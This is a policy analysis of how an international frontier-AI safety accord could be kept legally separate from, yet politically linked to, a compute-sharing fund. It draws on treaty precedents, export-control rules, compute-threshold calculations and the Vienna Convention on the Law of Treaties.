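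The quarrel over refused exports has not stopped inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because negotiators wrote detailed inspection rules into the treaty before anyone joined. A member that resents a refusal can complain at the annual conference, but it cannot keep inspectors out of declared plants in other countries. By July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

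Chemistry is also easier to inspect than biology. As Mahley explained in 2001, the main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable chemical plants, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could be misused. Frontier AI training is similarly easy to inspect as long as it needs very large data centres. The comparison suggests an AI accord should settle its inspection rules at the start. If members left them to a later protocol, any country could demand benefits in exchange for agreeing to it.

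The OPCW's most disputed expansion concerned weapons rather than trade. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that this went beyond the treaty and intruded on the powers of the UN Security Council. A separate technology fund would not have prevented that vote. A frontier state with similar fears would care more about the accord's voting rules and any clauses that fix its scope than about whether benefits are handled separately.

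### What 647 environmental agreements show

If promises to poorer countries were a main cause of expansion, treaties with funds should change more often than treaties without them. Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*. They counted the amendments to 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015, and the countries that joined each agreement after it took effect. They then compared agreements with different trade provisions, controlling for each agreement's length and age.

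Each additional type of trade restriction, such as a ban on importing hazardous waste, was associated with about 23% more amendments and 15% more accessions. Provisions that encourage trade had no clear association with either.

Morin and colleagues suggest two explanations. Restrictions can strengthen companies that profit from stricter rules, such as the makers of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and these companies lobby for more. Restrictions can also hurt businesses in countries outside the agreement, and those businesses press their governments to join. Several countries joined the Atlantic tuna convention, for example, after its members restricted imports of fish caught by outsiders' ships. The trade controls that Trager and colleagues propose for AI might have both effects. Firms that sold chip-tracking technology, for instance, would gain from tighter rules.

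Agreements with a funding mechanism had about two and a half times as many accessions as those without one, but only about half as many amendments, though the result for amendments is statistically weak. Special treatment for developing countries, such as longer deadlines, was associated with more accessions and more amendments. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that including a fund makes a treaty's text grow. It also gives some reason to worry about the trade penalties that others propose instead of a fund.

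However, it does not measure mission creep, because an amendment that speeds up a phase-out counts the same as one that adds a new subject. The whaling convention has had 70 amendments and is still about whaling. The researchers judged that about 90% of a random sample of 183 amendments had improved environmental governance or probably had. Most of this growth is of a kind that the members of an environmental treaty would want.

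The count also leaves out decisions of the parties, for which the researchers lacked data, and protocols, which they treated as separate treaties. A fund is most likely to widen a mandate through decisions about what it may pay for, so the study could miss much of a fund's effect. The associations in the study may not be causal either, because negotiators may put trade restrictions into the agreements they expect to develop. Drafters can still use the finding that trade restrictions were associated with more amendments only in agreements that had an explicit amendment procedure.

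### Growth without a benefit bargain

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has expanded further than most treaties, although it has not promised development benefits to anyone. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, especially by drug traffickers. In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, its members added terrorist financing. They later added the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with a formal standard in 2012, and extended their rules to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019.

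Powerful members wanted each of these steps, and the same tools worked for all of them. A bank that already checked its customers for drug money could also check them for links to terrorism. FATF has no founding treaty, so its members could revise its recommendations without asking parliaments to ratify the changes. Non-member countries had little say, but they risked being put on its lists if they ignored the new standards.

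Some governments also misused the standards on terrorist financing to restrict charities, and in 2023 FATF revised its recommendation on non-profit organisations in response. An AI accord could develop similarly. Inspectors who could find an undeclared training run might also be useful for enforcing copyright or sanctions, and a frontier state might be the first to suggest using them that way. Keeping a compute fund in a separate treaty would not prevent this.

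### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits are often cited as a warning that development demands can divert a safety effort from its original purpose. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, focused on frontier risks, but little more than two years later the New Delhi summit centred on development and adoption.

| Summit | Main themes | Support for the main declaration | Treatment of severe risks |
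|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Recognised the potential for "catastrophic" harm and promised cooperation on research |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU backed a separate ministerial statement | Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, and 16 companies made safety commitments |
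| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Brief references to safety and to earlier commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "People, planet and progress", with seven working areas | 86 countries, including the United States and China | General support for secure and trustworthy AI, with voluntary measures |

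Development did become more prominent in the summit series. India was the first developing country to host, and one of that summit's seven working areas was wider access to the resources needed to build AI. Another was safe and trusted AI, so safety had become one subject among several.

But rich countries made much of the change before New Delhi. South Korea put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety in 2024. France used the Paris summit partly to attract investment, and announced €109 billion of planned AI projects. Vice President JD Vance told the same meeting that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text dealt too weakly with national security. Days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

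The summit declarations had also included development language from the start. In the Bletchley declaration, governments supported helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the same text still covered catastrophic risk. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it committed them to so little that the United States could support it despite rejecting global governance of AI.

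The hosts' choices and the change of government in Washington therefore explain the shift better than demands from poorer countries do, though those demands helped to shape India's agenda. No treaty or permanent secretariat kept the summits to their first subject, so each host could choose new themes. Some of the safety work continued elsewhere. An international scientific report on AI safety, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, appeared before both the Paris and New Delhi summits. Developing countries also do not always push safety aside, since Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown summit.

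### When growth is useful, and when exclusion fails

An accord on such a fast-moving technology would be weaker if its mandate could never grow. Suppose the accord covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less. Members would have to lower the threshold, which would bring more companies under inspection without changing the accord's purpose.

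In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) similarly argues that measures to strengthen the treaty should cover the full range of biological threats, which now includes risks from AI and threats to agriculture and equipment. Morin and colleagues warn that agreements that never change can become "zombie" institutions, still in force but no longer suited to the problem. They note that governments have never amended the 1950 bird protection convention or the 1973 polar bear agreement.

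A frontier state may still find it hard to tell in advance whether a change to the accord is adaptation or mission creep. Lowering a compute threshold could be a response to new evidence or a way for rivals to burden the state's companies. The state has more reason to accept such changes if they require its consent, but it could then also block changes that everyone else needs.

Critics of separation also object that countries will not drop a demand just because drafters left it out. In 1991 small island states asked for an international insurance pool to compensate countries harmed by rising seas, but governments did not include it in the 1992 UN climate convention. The islands and other developing countries kept raising the issue at the convention's annual meetings, and in 2022 its members agreed to create a fund for loss and damage. The convention's articles on finance gave these countries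 an opening that a narrow AI accord would not, but their main opening was the annual meetings, and an accord would need meetings too.

Countries could also use the accord's budget to bring benefits back in. Inspections need funding every year, and a country that wanted chips could refuse to approve the budget until it got them, much as developing countries bargained over the IAEA's budget in 2003. Requests for implementation assistance could also grow, from a few chips for testing models to enough chips for training them.

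A separate benefit programme reduces pressure to expand the accord only if countries expect the programme to deliver. Delegates who raise access at the accord's meetings can take their request to the compute pool if it has chips and a working board. But if the pool is still mainly a proposal, like the Global Fund for AI, they have little reason to stop pressing the issue at the accord's meetings, the only place where frontier states need their agreement.

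## Can compute and model access be shared without weakening the accord?

A working compute pool might ease pressure on the accord, but the chips that train a model to spot crop disease can also train a dangerous model. A generous benefit programme could therefore create some of the risks that the accord's members have agreed to limit.

### How sharing could add to the danger

Sharing could make misuse easier by giving more people capable systems or the means to build them. Dennis and colleagues add that holding developers to the same security standards becomes harder when there are more of them, in more countries. Sharing could also add competitors at the frontier, and companies that fear losing customers to less careful rivals may cut safety testing short. This risk is awkward for benefit-sharing because some of its advocates want new developers in poorer countries to be able to compete.

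Money and training carry less of both risks. A government can spend a grant on nurses or fibre-optic cable, and if it wants advanced chips, it still has to find a seller and may need an export licence. Engineers can misuse their skills, but they can't train a large model without hardware. Dennis and colleagues count this interdependence as a difficulty for benefit-sharing, since each resource is worth much less without the others. It also makes sharing safer, but less so as a country accumulates benefits. A country might get training from China, money from a UN fund and chips from an American company without any of the three considering the combination.

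Some sharing makes everyone safer. Dennis and colleagues cite AI that defends against cyberattacks and AI that finds signs of a new disease in public health data. They compare these to the satellite-tracking data that the United States gives other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. They would start with internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health and farming, which donors could fund now at little risk.

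### Six ways to share access

The table starts with the option that leaves the provider most control.

| Option | Recipient's independence | What the provider can monitor or withdraw | Main misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded applications, such as a crop-advice service | Low; people use a finished tool | Can see how people use the service, and can stop paying for it | Small, and mostly local, such as abuse of personal data |
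| Hosted model access | Low to moderate; developers build products on a model they don't control | Can log requests, and close accounts at once | Users trick the model into helping with an attack |
| Rented cloud computing | Moderate; customers choose their own models and data | Can check customers and patterns of chip use, and cut off access at once | A customer hides a dangerous training run |
| Regional GPU pool | Fairly high; member countries run it together | Donors see what the operator reports, and can withhold future money | The operator misses or permits a dangerous run |
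| Exported chips | High; the owner decides how to use them | Seller can refuse further sales and servicing, but cannot recover the chips | Smuggling, resale or undeclared training |
| Released weights | Highest for that model, though running it still takes chips | Nothing once people have downloaded it | Anyone can remove the safeguards for good |

With hosted access, a company can limit how far outside developers may modify its model and apply stricter safeguards to some users than others. Governments can also interrupt this access. In 2026, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a foreign hospital that relied on one of those models would have had to find a replacement quickly.

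How much cloud customers can do depends on what they rent. Skilled developers may want direct access to the hardware, which lets them build almost anything. Others need only a platform with ready-made tools, where the provider can see and restrict more. Even when customers rent bare hardware, Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could classify workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. A large training run usually keeps many linked chips busy for weeks, whereas a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily activity. A determined customer could still spread a run across several providers or rent through a front company.

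Once chips have been delivered, similar checks need the owner's cooperation or a mechanism in the chip itself. Engineers might build adjustable controls into future chips, but Dennis and colleagues say this needs substantial research, and it would not cover chips already sold.

The last option in the table is popular with advocates of wider access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) urged governments to commit to open-weight models at the New Delhi summit. It also called for shared public infrastructure to host multilingual models and distribute computing credits, and for licences with safeguards so that openness would not spread risks. A licence may deter a company that has a reputation and assets to lose, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

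### What a regional pool could train

Regional pools fall in the middle of the table and have some political support. Besides the proposal at Bridgetown, Nigeria suggested in October that African countries combine their computing resources. *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the aim as letting researchers run projects that no single country could manage.

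Suppose a pool has 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia's published figure for the H200 is about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the pool achieves 40% of that speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds:

**1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations a year**

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require approval and monitoring for training any model with more than 10²² total operations, and ban training above 10²⁴. If the pool trained a single model, it would reach the first limit in seven hours and the second in 29 days. In a year it could do about twelve times as much training as the treaty allows for any one model. It could match the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations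 used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in under four months.

Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ operations, which the pool would pass in 42 minutes, to 10²⁵, which would take it almost ten months. The pool would need eight years to reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold for American developers under President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. It would be poorly suited to frontier development, but inspectors would still have to monitor it under a strict treaty.

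The rules for sharing the chips therefore matter as much as their number. If 15 countries each used an equal share for a year, each could perform about 8.3 × 10²³ operations, just under the treaty's limit. Two countries that pooled their shares to train one model would exceed it. Most users would need far less. A university team with ten chips could train for 29 days before it needed approval, so the operator could focus on the few requests for large blocks of time.

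Newer chips would change these results. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H200 at the same precision, so 1,000 B200s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 13 days, and a single country's share would exceed the ban's threshold within a year. A donor that promised "1,000 chips" without naming a model could more than double the pool's computing power at the next upgrade.

Better training methods have a similar effect without any new hardware. Suppose the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴ in two years, and the pool could do it in 29 days instead of about nine months. A fixed threshold would by then allow models it was meant to stop. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal that members review the threshold at least once a year, and another that they revise it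 as often as every couple of months.

Each reduction would also limit how much computing the pool's users could do on a single model. If the accord's members lowered the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, users could legally run the pool for only three days on any one model. Countries that had joined partly for access to the chips would have a reason to oppose the change, even if the evidence for it was good. Keeping the pool in a separate treaty would not remove that reason.

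Such thresholds also miss some misuse. Someone who wants a dangerous model can download an existing model and retrain it to ignore its safeguards, which takes a small fraction of the computing its developer used. A pool's operator would have to know what its users were doing as well as how much computing they used.

### What American export rules allow

The United States promotes the export of AI packages to its partners, but also restricts which countries and companies can use its best chips. In January 2026, new licensing rules gave Nvidia a way to sell its H200 chip to China again, while Congress was becoming more interested in restricting China's cloud access to advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that the two developments sent mixed signals about American aims.

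*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but do not clearly cover renting the same chips remotely. IAPS supports a bill that would give the government clear authority over such rentals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had been using about 2,300 leading chips through remote rental.

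On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close the gap. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Officials will judge each application on its merits. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

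The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. INF Tech's chips would have totalled about three times the threshold even if each had been no faster than an H200.

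A regional pool could probably stay within this part of the rule. Haiti, for example, belongs to the Caribbean Community and is under an American arms embargo, but an equal one-fifteenth share of the 1,000 H200s would give Haitian companies less than a tenth of the threshold. A Chinese company that rented most of the pool, however, would exceed the threshold.

The pool's location could cause more trouble. The Commerce Department now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are too likely to divert them. It also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Barbados and Nigeria are in none of these groups, so donors could place a pool there more easily than in Brazil or Southeast Asia.

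The department made an exception in the five countries for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Brazil without the new licence, while a computing pool owned by Latin American governments would need one. This favours rented computing over a pool that its members control, so recipients would be less independent with the same number of chips.

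The rule is less strict about models. The department formally withdrew a Biden-era framework that it had never enforced, and with it a special export category for model weights. But the interruption to Anthropic's models earlier in the year showed that the government can still restrict access to a particular model if it sees a security risk. Export policy may change again soon, because the department is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

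Offering chips as a reason to join an accord would meet an older objection from national security officials. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments once adjusted export controls only when the threat, the technology or an adversary's behaviour changed, and never used them as "bargaining chips". That began to change under President Biden. If the United States relaxed its controls for accord members, it would be trading a security measure for their membership. This would be easiest to defend if membership itself made the chips safer, for example by letting inspectors visit the data centre that housed them.

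### Safety conditions and the formal tie

The contract for a shared pool of chips could protect the accord by banning training above the accord's threshold, requiring users to explain large projects and letting the operator stop a suspicious one. But if the contract made the use of chips depend on obeying the accord's limits, it would create the legal linkage that a two-track design is meant to avoid.

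Tying the pool to the accord could cause problems even if the pool were open to countries outside the accord. If the pool's contract referred to whatever threshold the accord's members had most recently set, non-members would have to obey a limit they had no vote on. If the contract stated its own number instead, the two instruments would be more independent, but the number would soon be out of date.

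If the pool's board ruled on breaches itself, it would need technical staff much like the accord's inspectors. If the inspectors ruled on them for the board, the accord would have begun to allocate benefits, a modest case of mission creep that started as a precaution.

The problem is smaller for funded applications and training, which need few such safety conditions. It is worst for chips and powerful models, which countries with data centres also want most.

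Conditions can also be used to coerce recipients. Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax them in return for an agreement that mainly preserved its lead. Even well-meant safety rules can entrench an inequality, as the NPT did between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. If donors required chips that transmitted data on their use, recipients could no longer use them entirely as they wished. Xinhua reports that Mia Mottley of Barbados said at Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". Few countries would feel they had this freedom if a donor could monitor every project and stop any of them.

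The United States already attaches penalties to its export rules. In the November rule, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. If Malaysia failed to stop a local company from serving Chinese customers, for instance, other Malaysian exporters might suffer. These penalties are meant to control American technology rather than enforce a treaty, but a government considering an AI accord could reasonably expect similar treatment.

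Written conditions on access can limit a donor's power to coerce recipients. If a contract allows suspension only for unapproved training above a stated limit, a country can cite it when a donor threatens to cut off access over a vote at the UN. The country has no such protection if access depends entirely on the donor's discretion. However, formally tying access to the accord also makes the two harder to keep separate.

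### What countries can get without an offer

Some of these benefits may be poor incentives because countries can get them elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues call benefit-sharing potentially redundant because most of the world could already download models near the frontier in early 2025.

A free open-weight model weakens an offer of model access just as a rival's package does. Suppose hosted access to a leading model is worth 10 to a country, and a free open-weight model would give it 8. Even if every member and no outsider received the hosted model, joining would add only 2, which is half of what the country needs if membership otherwise leaves it 4 worse off, as in the earlier example.

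The argument is weaker for the poorest users, who could not easily afford even the falling prices of early 2025. Low prices also may not last. Dennis and colleagues warn that rising training costs could leave fewer companies in the market, and less competition might mean fewer free models and smaller price cuts.

The argument is also much weaker for compute than for models. A country that downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and a model that answers questions for a national health service needs a lot of them. Good open-weight models could make a compute pool more attractive, since its members would have more to run on it. Chips would remain a useful incentive after hosted access had lost most of its value, but chips are harder to control.

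The accord could make model access scarce again. If its members restricted the release of the most capable open-weight models, hosted access would be worth more, and the frontier states would decide who got it. More countries might then see reason to join, though some would sign to regain access they used to have for free.

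## How can the tracks be kept apart in law and connected in politics?

A safety accord and a compute fund can legally be one treaty even if they are written as two documents. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a single treaty to consist of "two or more related instruments". If negotiators present the accord and the fund as halves of one bargain, a recipient could argue that they are one treaty and that a donor who fails to pay has broken it.

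The United States has never ratified the convention, but many of its rules also apply as custom, the unwritten law that states accept as binding. The International Court of Justice (1997) found that the rules on ending treaties largely reflect custom. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about the rules on interpretation.

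### Reading the accord in light of the fund

Under Article 31, states must read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. It also includes a document that only some of them made, if the others accepted it as related.

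Having different members helps keep the fund and the accord legally separate. Suppose an accord obliges its members to "cooperate in managing catastrophic risk", and on the same day all of them sign a fund charter that calls access to computing power essential to managing that risk. A country that was refused chips could cite the charter as evidence that "cooperate" includes supplying them. Its argument would be much weaker if only eight donors and twenty recipients had signed the charter and the accord's other members had never accepted it as related to the accord.

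Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, recommend the opposite structure for the UN's talks. They propose a single Global AI Governance Roadmap, with one annex on evaluating frontier models and another on access to computing power, perhaps supported by a voluntary trust fund. They argue that work on climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments brought scattered efforts into one framework. The Roadmap would not be a treaty, because the UN dialogue does not draft binding texts. If governments later made it a treaty, anyone interpreting the safety annex would have to read it alongside the annex on access.

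Members' decisions after signing can also affect how the accord is interpreted. According to the UN General Assembly conclusions, a decision by a conference of the parties can count as an agreed interpretation if it expresses real agreement on what the treaty means. The decision need not be legally binding, and a state's silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. If the accord's members decided by consensus that managing risk "requires fair access to compute", a frontier state that disagreed would need to object at once.

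This kind of growth has limits. Under the conclusions, states are presumed to be interpreting a treaty rather than amending it, and international law does not generally recognise amendment through practice alone. A decision might broaden the meaning of "cooperate", but it probably could not create a duty to deliver 1,000 chips.

### Changing the text

Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set the default rules for amending a treaty. Members can amend it by agreement, but they must notify every state that has consented to the treaty and let it join the negotiations. An amendment does not bind a member that rejects it, so under these rules other countries could not outvote a frontier state and force it to share chips, with or without a separate fund.

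Keeping the tracks legally separate lets donors and recipients double the fund or change its board without reopening the accord. If governments reopen the accord even for a small change, some members may propose larger ones.

The default rules can also leave members with different duties. If only half the members accepted a lower compute threshold, they would have to declare training runs that the others could keep private. Article 41 lets a few members change the treaty among themselves, provided they respect the others' rights and the treaty's purpose. Under this rule, a frontier state and three data-centre hosts could add a chip-sharing deal to the accord. They would do better to put the deal in a separate document, since other members might treat a clause in the accord as a precedent.

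### Why a missed payment does not release the recipient

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, defined as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Missing a payment to a separate fund does not breach the accord, so Article 60 would not entitle the recipient to refuse inspectors.

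A dispute over the Danube tested this rule. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the river. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia prepared to divert the river on its own. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated, partly because it thought Czechoslovakia had violated other treaties and general international law. The International Court of Justice ruled that only a material breach of the treaty itself could justify termination. It held that the 1977 treaty was still in force, even though both countries had failed to comply with it.

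A careless cross-reference could undo this protection. If the accord said that members "shall implement this accord together with the Fund Agreement", a missed payment could become a breach of the accord. A milder phrase in the preamble, such as "recognising that safety and access to compute depend on each other", would create no duty to pay, but it would make access look like part of the accord's purpose. Any later promise of access would then look essential.

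The consequences would depend on how serious the breach was. In a treaty with many members, Article 60 lets a specially affected state suspend its duties towards the state at fault. Any member not at fault can suspend its duties towards all the others if the breach radically changes every member's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a secret training run by a frontier state might have the same effect on an AI accord. A late grant probably would not, but a recipient might claim to be specially affected and turn away inspectors from the donor's country.

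A recipient might instead argue that it joined only because of the money and that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this argument only if the change was unforeseen, affected an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed the duties still to be performed. Late aid would be hard to call unforeseen, and it makes inspections less worthwhile for the recipient without changing what they involve. A donor would also have trouble getting out of a binding fund agreement. When governments drafted the convention in 1968, they refused to let a state end a treaty because of serious financial difficulties, but recognised that these might excuse a missed payment.

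Countermeasures open a more serious gap in the separation. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, explains that the wronged state may suspend a duty unrelated to the one that was broken. If the fund were a binding treaty and a donor broke it, a recipient might therefore suspend duties it owed the donor under the accord.

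Before responding, the recipient would have to demand payment. Its response would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it could not violate other members' rights. It would be hard to refuse inspectors who worked for all members without violating those rights. Drafters can rule out such a response entirely by stating in the accord that no member may suspend its safety duties because of events outside the accord.

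Another way to avoid the problem is to make the fund's pledges voluntary, because a donor who fails to pay then breaks no legal duty. A donor can also stop voluntary aid to a country that leaves the accord. The International Law Commission gives the withdrawal of voluntary aid as an example of retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

### Clauses that hold the accord's scope

**A closed list of risks.** The accord could name each danger it covers, such as loss of control over an AI system or its use to make biological weapons, and leave out phrases like "and other serious risks". The 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court has such a list, covering genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of a court in 1989 to get help against drug traffickers, but the negotiators left drug trafficking out, and it is still not on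 the list. Members have since added new war crimes, so a closed list can still grow under its existing headings. However, it would not cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

An AI accord could have a demanding amendment rule like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a single vote against an ordinary amendment defeats it. Members of the Convention can make technical changes to its annexes more easily, and in 2019 they used this route to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. An AI accord could likewise allow a quick procedure for lowering a compute threshold, but let members add a new risk only if no member objected. The text would have to say which changes counted as technical, or members would fight over that instead.

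**A separate budget and secretariat.** When governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they could have given its monitoring to the IAEA, which also promotes nuclear technology. Instead, they created a new organisation with its own staff and membership dues. The treaty is not yet in force, but its preparatory commission already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations and trains members to use the data. The commission has no nuclear power programme that members could trade against the monitoring budget. Its work has still grown a little to include sharing data with tsunami warning centres.

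**The parties can state that neither instrument is conditional on the other.** In their peace treaty of March 1979, Egypt and Israel promised to carry out their duties "independently of any instrument external to this Treaty". Egypt had wanted to tie the peace to progress on Palestinian self-rule, and Israel had resisted. The two governments then weakened the clause in agreed minutes. These say that the clause must not be read as contradicting the earlier Camp David framework, but also that this rule does not contravene the clause, so each side could quote the sentence it preferred.

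The clause separating an AI benefit-sharing fund from the safety accord should state only that no legal duty under one instrument depends on the other. If the fund's charter instead said that membership of the accord "shall have no bearing" on grants, donors could no longer favour members, and the political link would disappear.

### Political connections, and where they become legal ones

The United States supported the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty through a separate aid law, the *Special International Security Assistance Act of 1979*. In the same law, Congress asked the president to encourage investment in other countries of the region "should they join in Middle East peace agreements". This offered them a reward for joining and left the treaty's text unchanged.

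The simplest way to connect the tracks politically is to sign the accord and the fund agreement at the same ceremony. Donors make their pledges in front of the recipients, so a government may think the money is more likely to arrive. This gives it more reason to join the accord, provided that countries outside the accord do not also expect more money. The ceremony creates a legal link if the closing document calls the two texts "an integral whole". Separate closing documents and separate lists of signatories reduce that risk.

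Donors can also promise to pay once enough countries have joined the accord. Suppose a fund worth 10 to each country opens when the accord has 40 members, and pays members and non-members alike. The fortieth country has a strong reason to join, because its signature raises its chance of receiving the money from zero to perhaps 0.8. The fund gives the forty-first country no reason to join, since it is already open. It gives the tenth little reason, because that country cannot tell whether 30 more will follow.

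Donors therefore make a trigger more useful by naming the countries that matter most, as the ozone donors did when they set aside extra money for China and India. The trigger remains a political commitment if donors announce it in a budget speech or joint statement. If the fund's charter obliges them to pay when the accord reaches 40 members, the money legally depends on the accord. But the members' safety duties still don't depend on the money, so no member gets an excuse to refuse inspectors.

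Money paid into a trust account before the accord takes effect raises a government's expected gain because the government can check that the money is there. The donor might require the trustee to return the money if the accord has not taken effect within five years, which already makes payment depend on the accord in a limited way. A rule that only members may draw on the account would fully link the account to the accord in law.

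Matching review dates helps to keep countries in the accord. If donors decide on new money in the same year that the accord's members review compliance, each member knows that donors will have its recent record in mind. The meetings should be some months apart and have different voting rules, or a country could block decisions in one to get its way in the other, as India did at the WTO in 2014. The tracks become legally connected if the accord's review must judge whether the fund is adequate, or if safety duties expire when donors do not renew the fund.

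Donor eligibility rules have the most direct effect on the participation condition, because they lower the chance that a country outside the accord will be paid. In the earlier example, cutting that chance from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to make the country join. An aid agency might announce that it will normally consider only accord members for computing grants. The link remains political as long as a minister can freely make exceptions. A law or fund charter that forbids payments to outsiders creates a legal link, although a national law does not change the accord's text or give other governments a claim under it.

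American law on aid to Egypt falls in between. Congress made $320 million of military aid for 2026 conditional on the Secretary of State making certain findings on human rights, but the Secretary can waive this condition for national security reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026).

### Is a promise outside the treaty easier to break?

Developing countries have good reason to distrust a benefit that is not in the accord. They would be taking on binding duties in return for money that a new government in the donor country could legally cancel. If the promise were in the treaty, they could at least accuse the donor of a breach, which diplomats and courts take seriously.

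How well the tracks can be kept apart in law and connected in politics depends on how much of the money the donor has already paid out. Suppose a treaty obliges a donor to pay $60 million over five years, but recipients see only a 50% chance that it will, so the promise is worth $30 million to them. If the donor instead puts $40 million in a trust account on the day of signing, and recipients trust the trustee, they are $10 million better off without a treaty duty. Few states could enforce such a duty, since the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its jurisdiction.

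A donor that pays in advance can keep some influence if the trustee releases the money in yearly instalments and the donor may redirect later ones. However, this makes the recipient less certain of getting the money.

Unfunded promises outside a treaty can also last if the donor has its own reasons to keep them. American military aid to Egypt has continued for 47 years since the peace treaty, and for 2026 it comes to $1.375 billion. When President Trump paused foreign aid in 2025, he exempted military financing for Egypt and Israel (Sharp 2025, *Egypt*). The United States wants peace on Israel's border and fast passage for its warships through the Suez Canal. All the military aid also goes to American defence contractors, who presumably want it to continue. Computing credits that recipients had to spend with the donor's cloud companies might create a similar group of supporters, though recipients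 would have less choice.

Even this aid has not been fully reliable. For fiscal years 2020 to 2023, the Biden administration and Congress used provisions in the yearly spending laws to withhold or redirect $750 million of it, about 14% of the four-year total at the usual $1.3 billion a year. The current conditions concern human rights, according to the Congressional Research Service, and are unrelated to whether Egypt keeps the peace. A country in an AI accord could likewise lose money while meeting every safety duty.

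### What legislatures control

In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can always block one. Spending needs a law passed by both houses, and Congress decides most foreign aid a year at a time. Separate instruments let a senator who dislikes foreign aid vote for the accord but not the fund, though they also let Congress approve the accord and leave the fund empty.

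Moving the promise into the accord would not solve this, because under the US Constitution the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, one of its conditions was that the United States would make no payment under the convention without a further law. A president could instead ask both houses to approve an AI accord by ordinary legislation. This would avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, but future Congresses would still decide whether to fund later payments.

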